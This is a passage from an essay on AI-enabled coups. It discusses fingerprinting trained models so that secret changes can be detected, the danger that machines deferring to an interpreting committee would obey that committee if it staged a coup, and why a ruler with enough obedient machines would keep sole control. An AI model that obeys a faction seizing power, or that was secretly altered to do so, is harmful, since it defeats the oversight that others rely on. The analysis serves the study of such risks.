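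The council would also have to know that nobody had secretly changed the rule. Forethought proposes recording a digital fingerprint of each AI model after training and keeping copies in several safe places, so that people can check whether anyone has altered the model. This would make a breach visible, as regular council meetings did in Boix and Svolik's model. But if the ruler already controlled enough other machines when his allies noticed the change, they could do no more about it than Stalin's colleagues could about the cancelled meetings.

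Somebody also has to decide what the agreement means in cases nobody foresaw. The AI could follow a committee's rulings, but Forethought warns that if an army of machines always obeyed the committee's interpretations, the committee could stage a coup itself. Human soldiers would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government, but machines that had learned to defer to the court might obey it.

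Both the ruler and his allies might still want such an arrangement if they made it early enough. A contender who needs thirty officers gains from a system that can enforce his promises, just as he gains from a strong court in Myerson's model. The officers can demand it while he still has too few machines to win without them. Once he has enough machines that obey only him, he can get by force what he used to get by making promises, and he has no reason to put the machines under anyone else's control.
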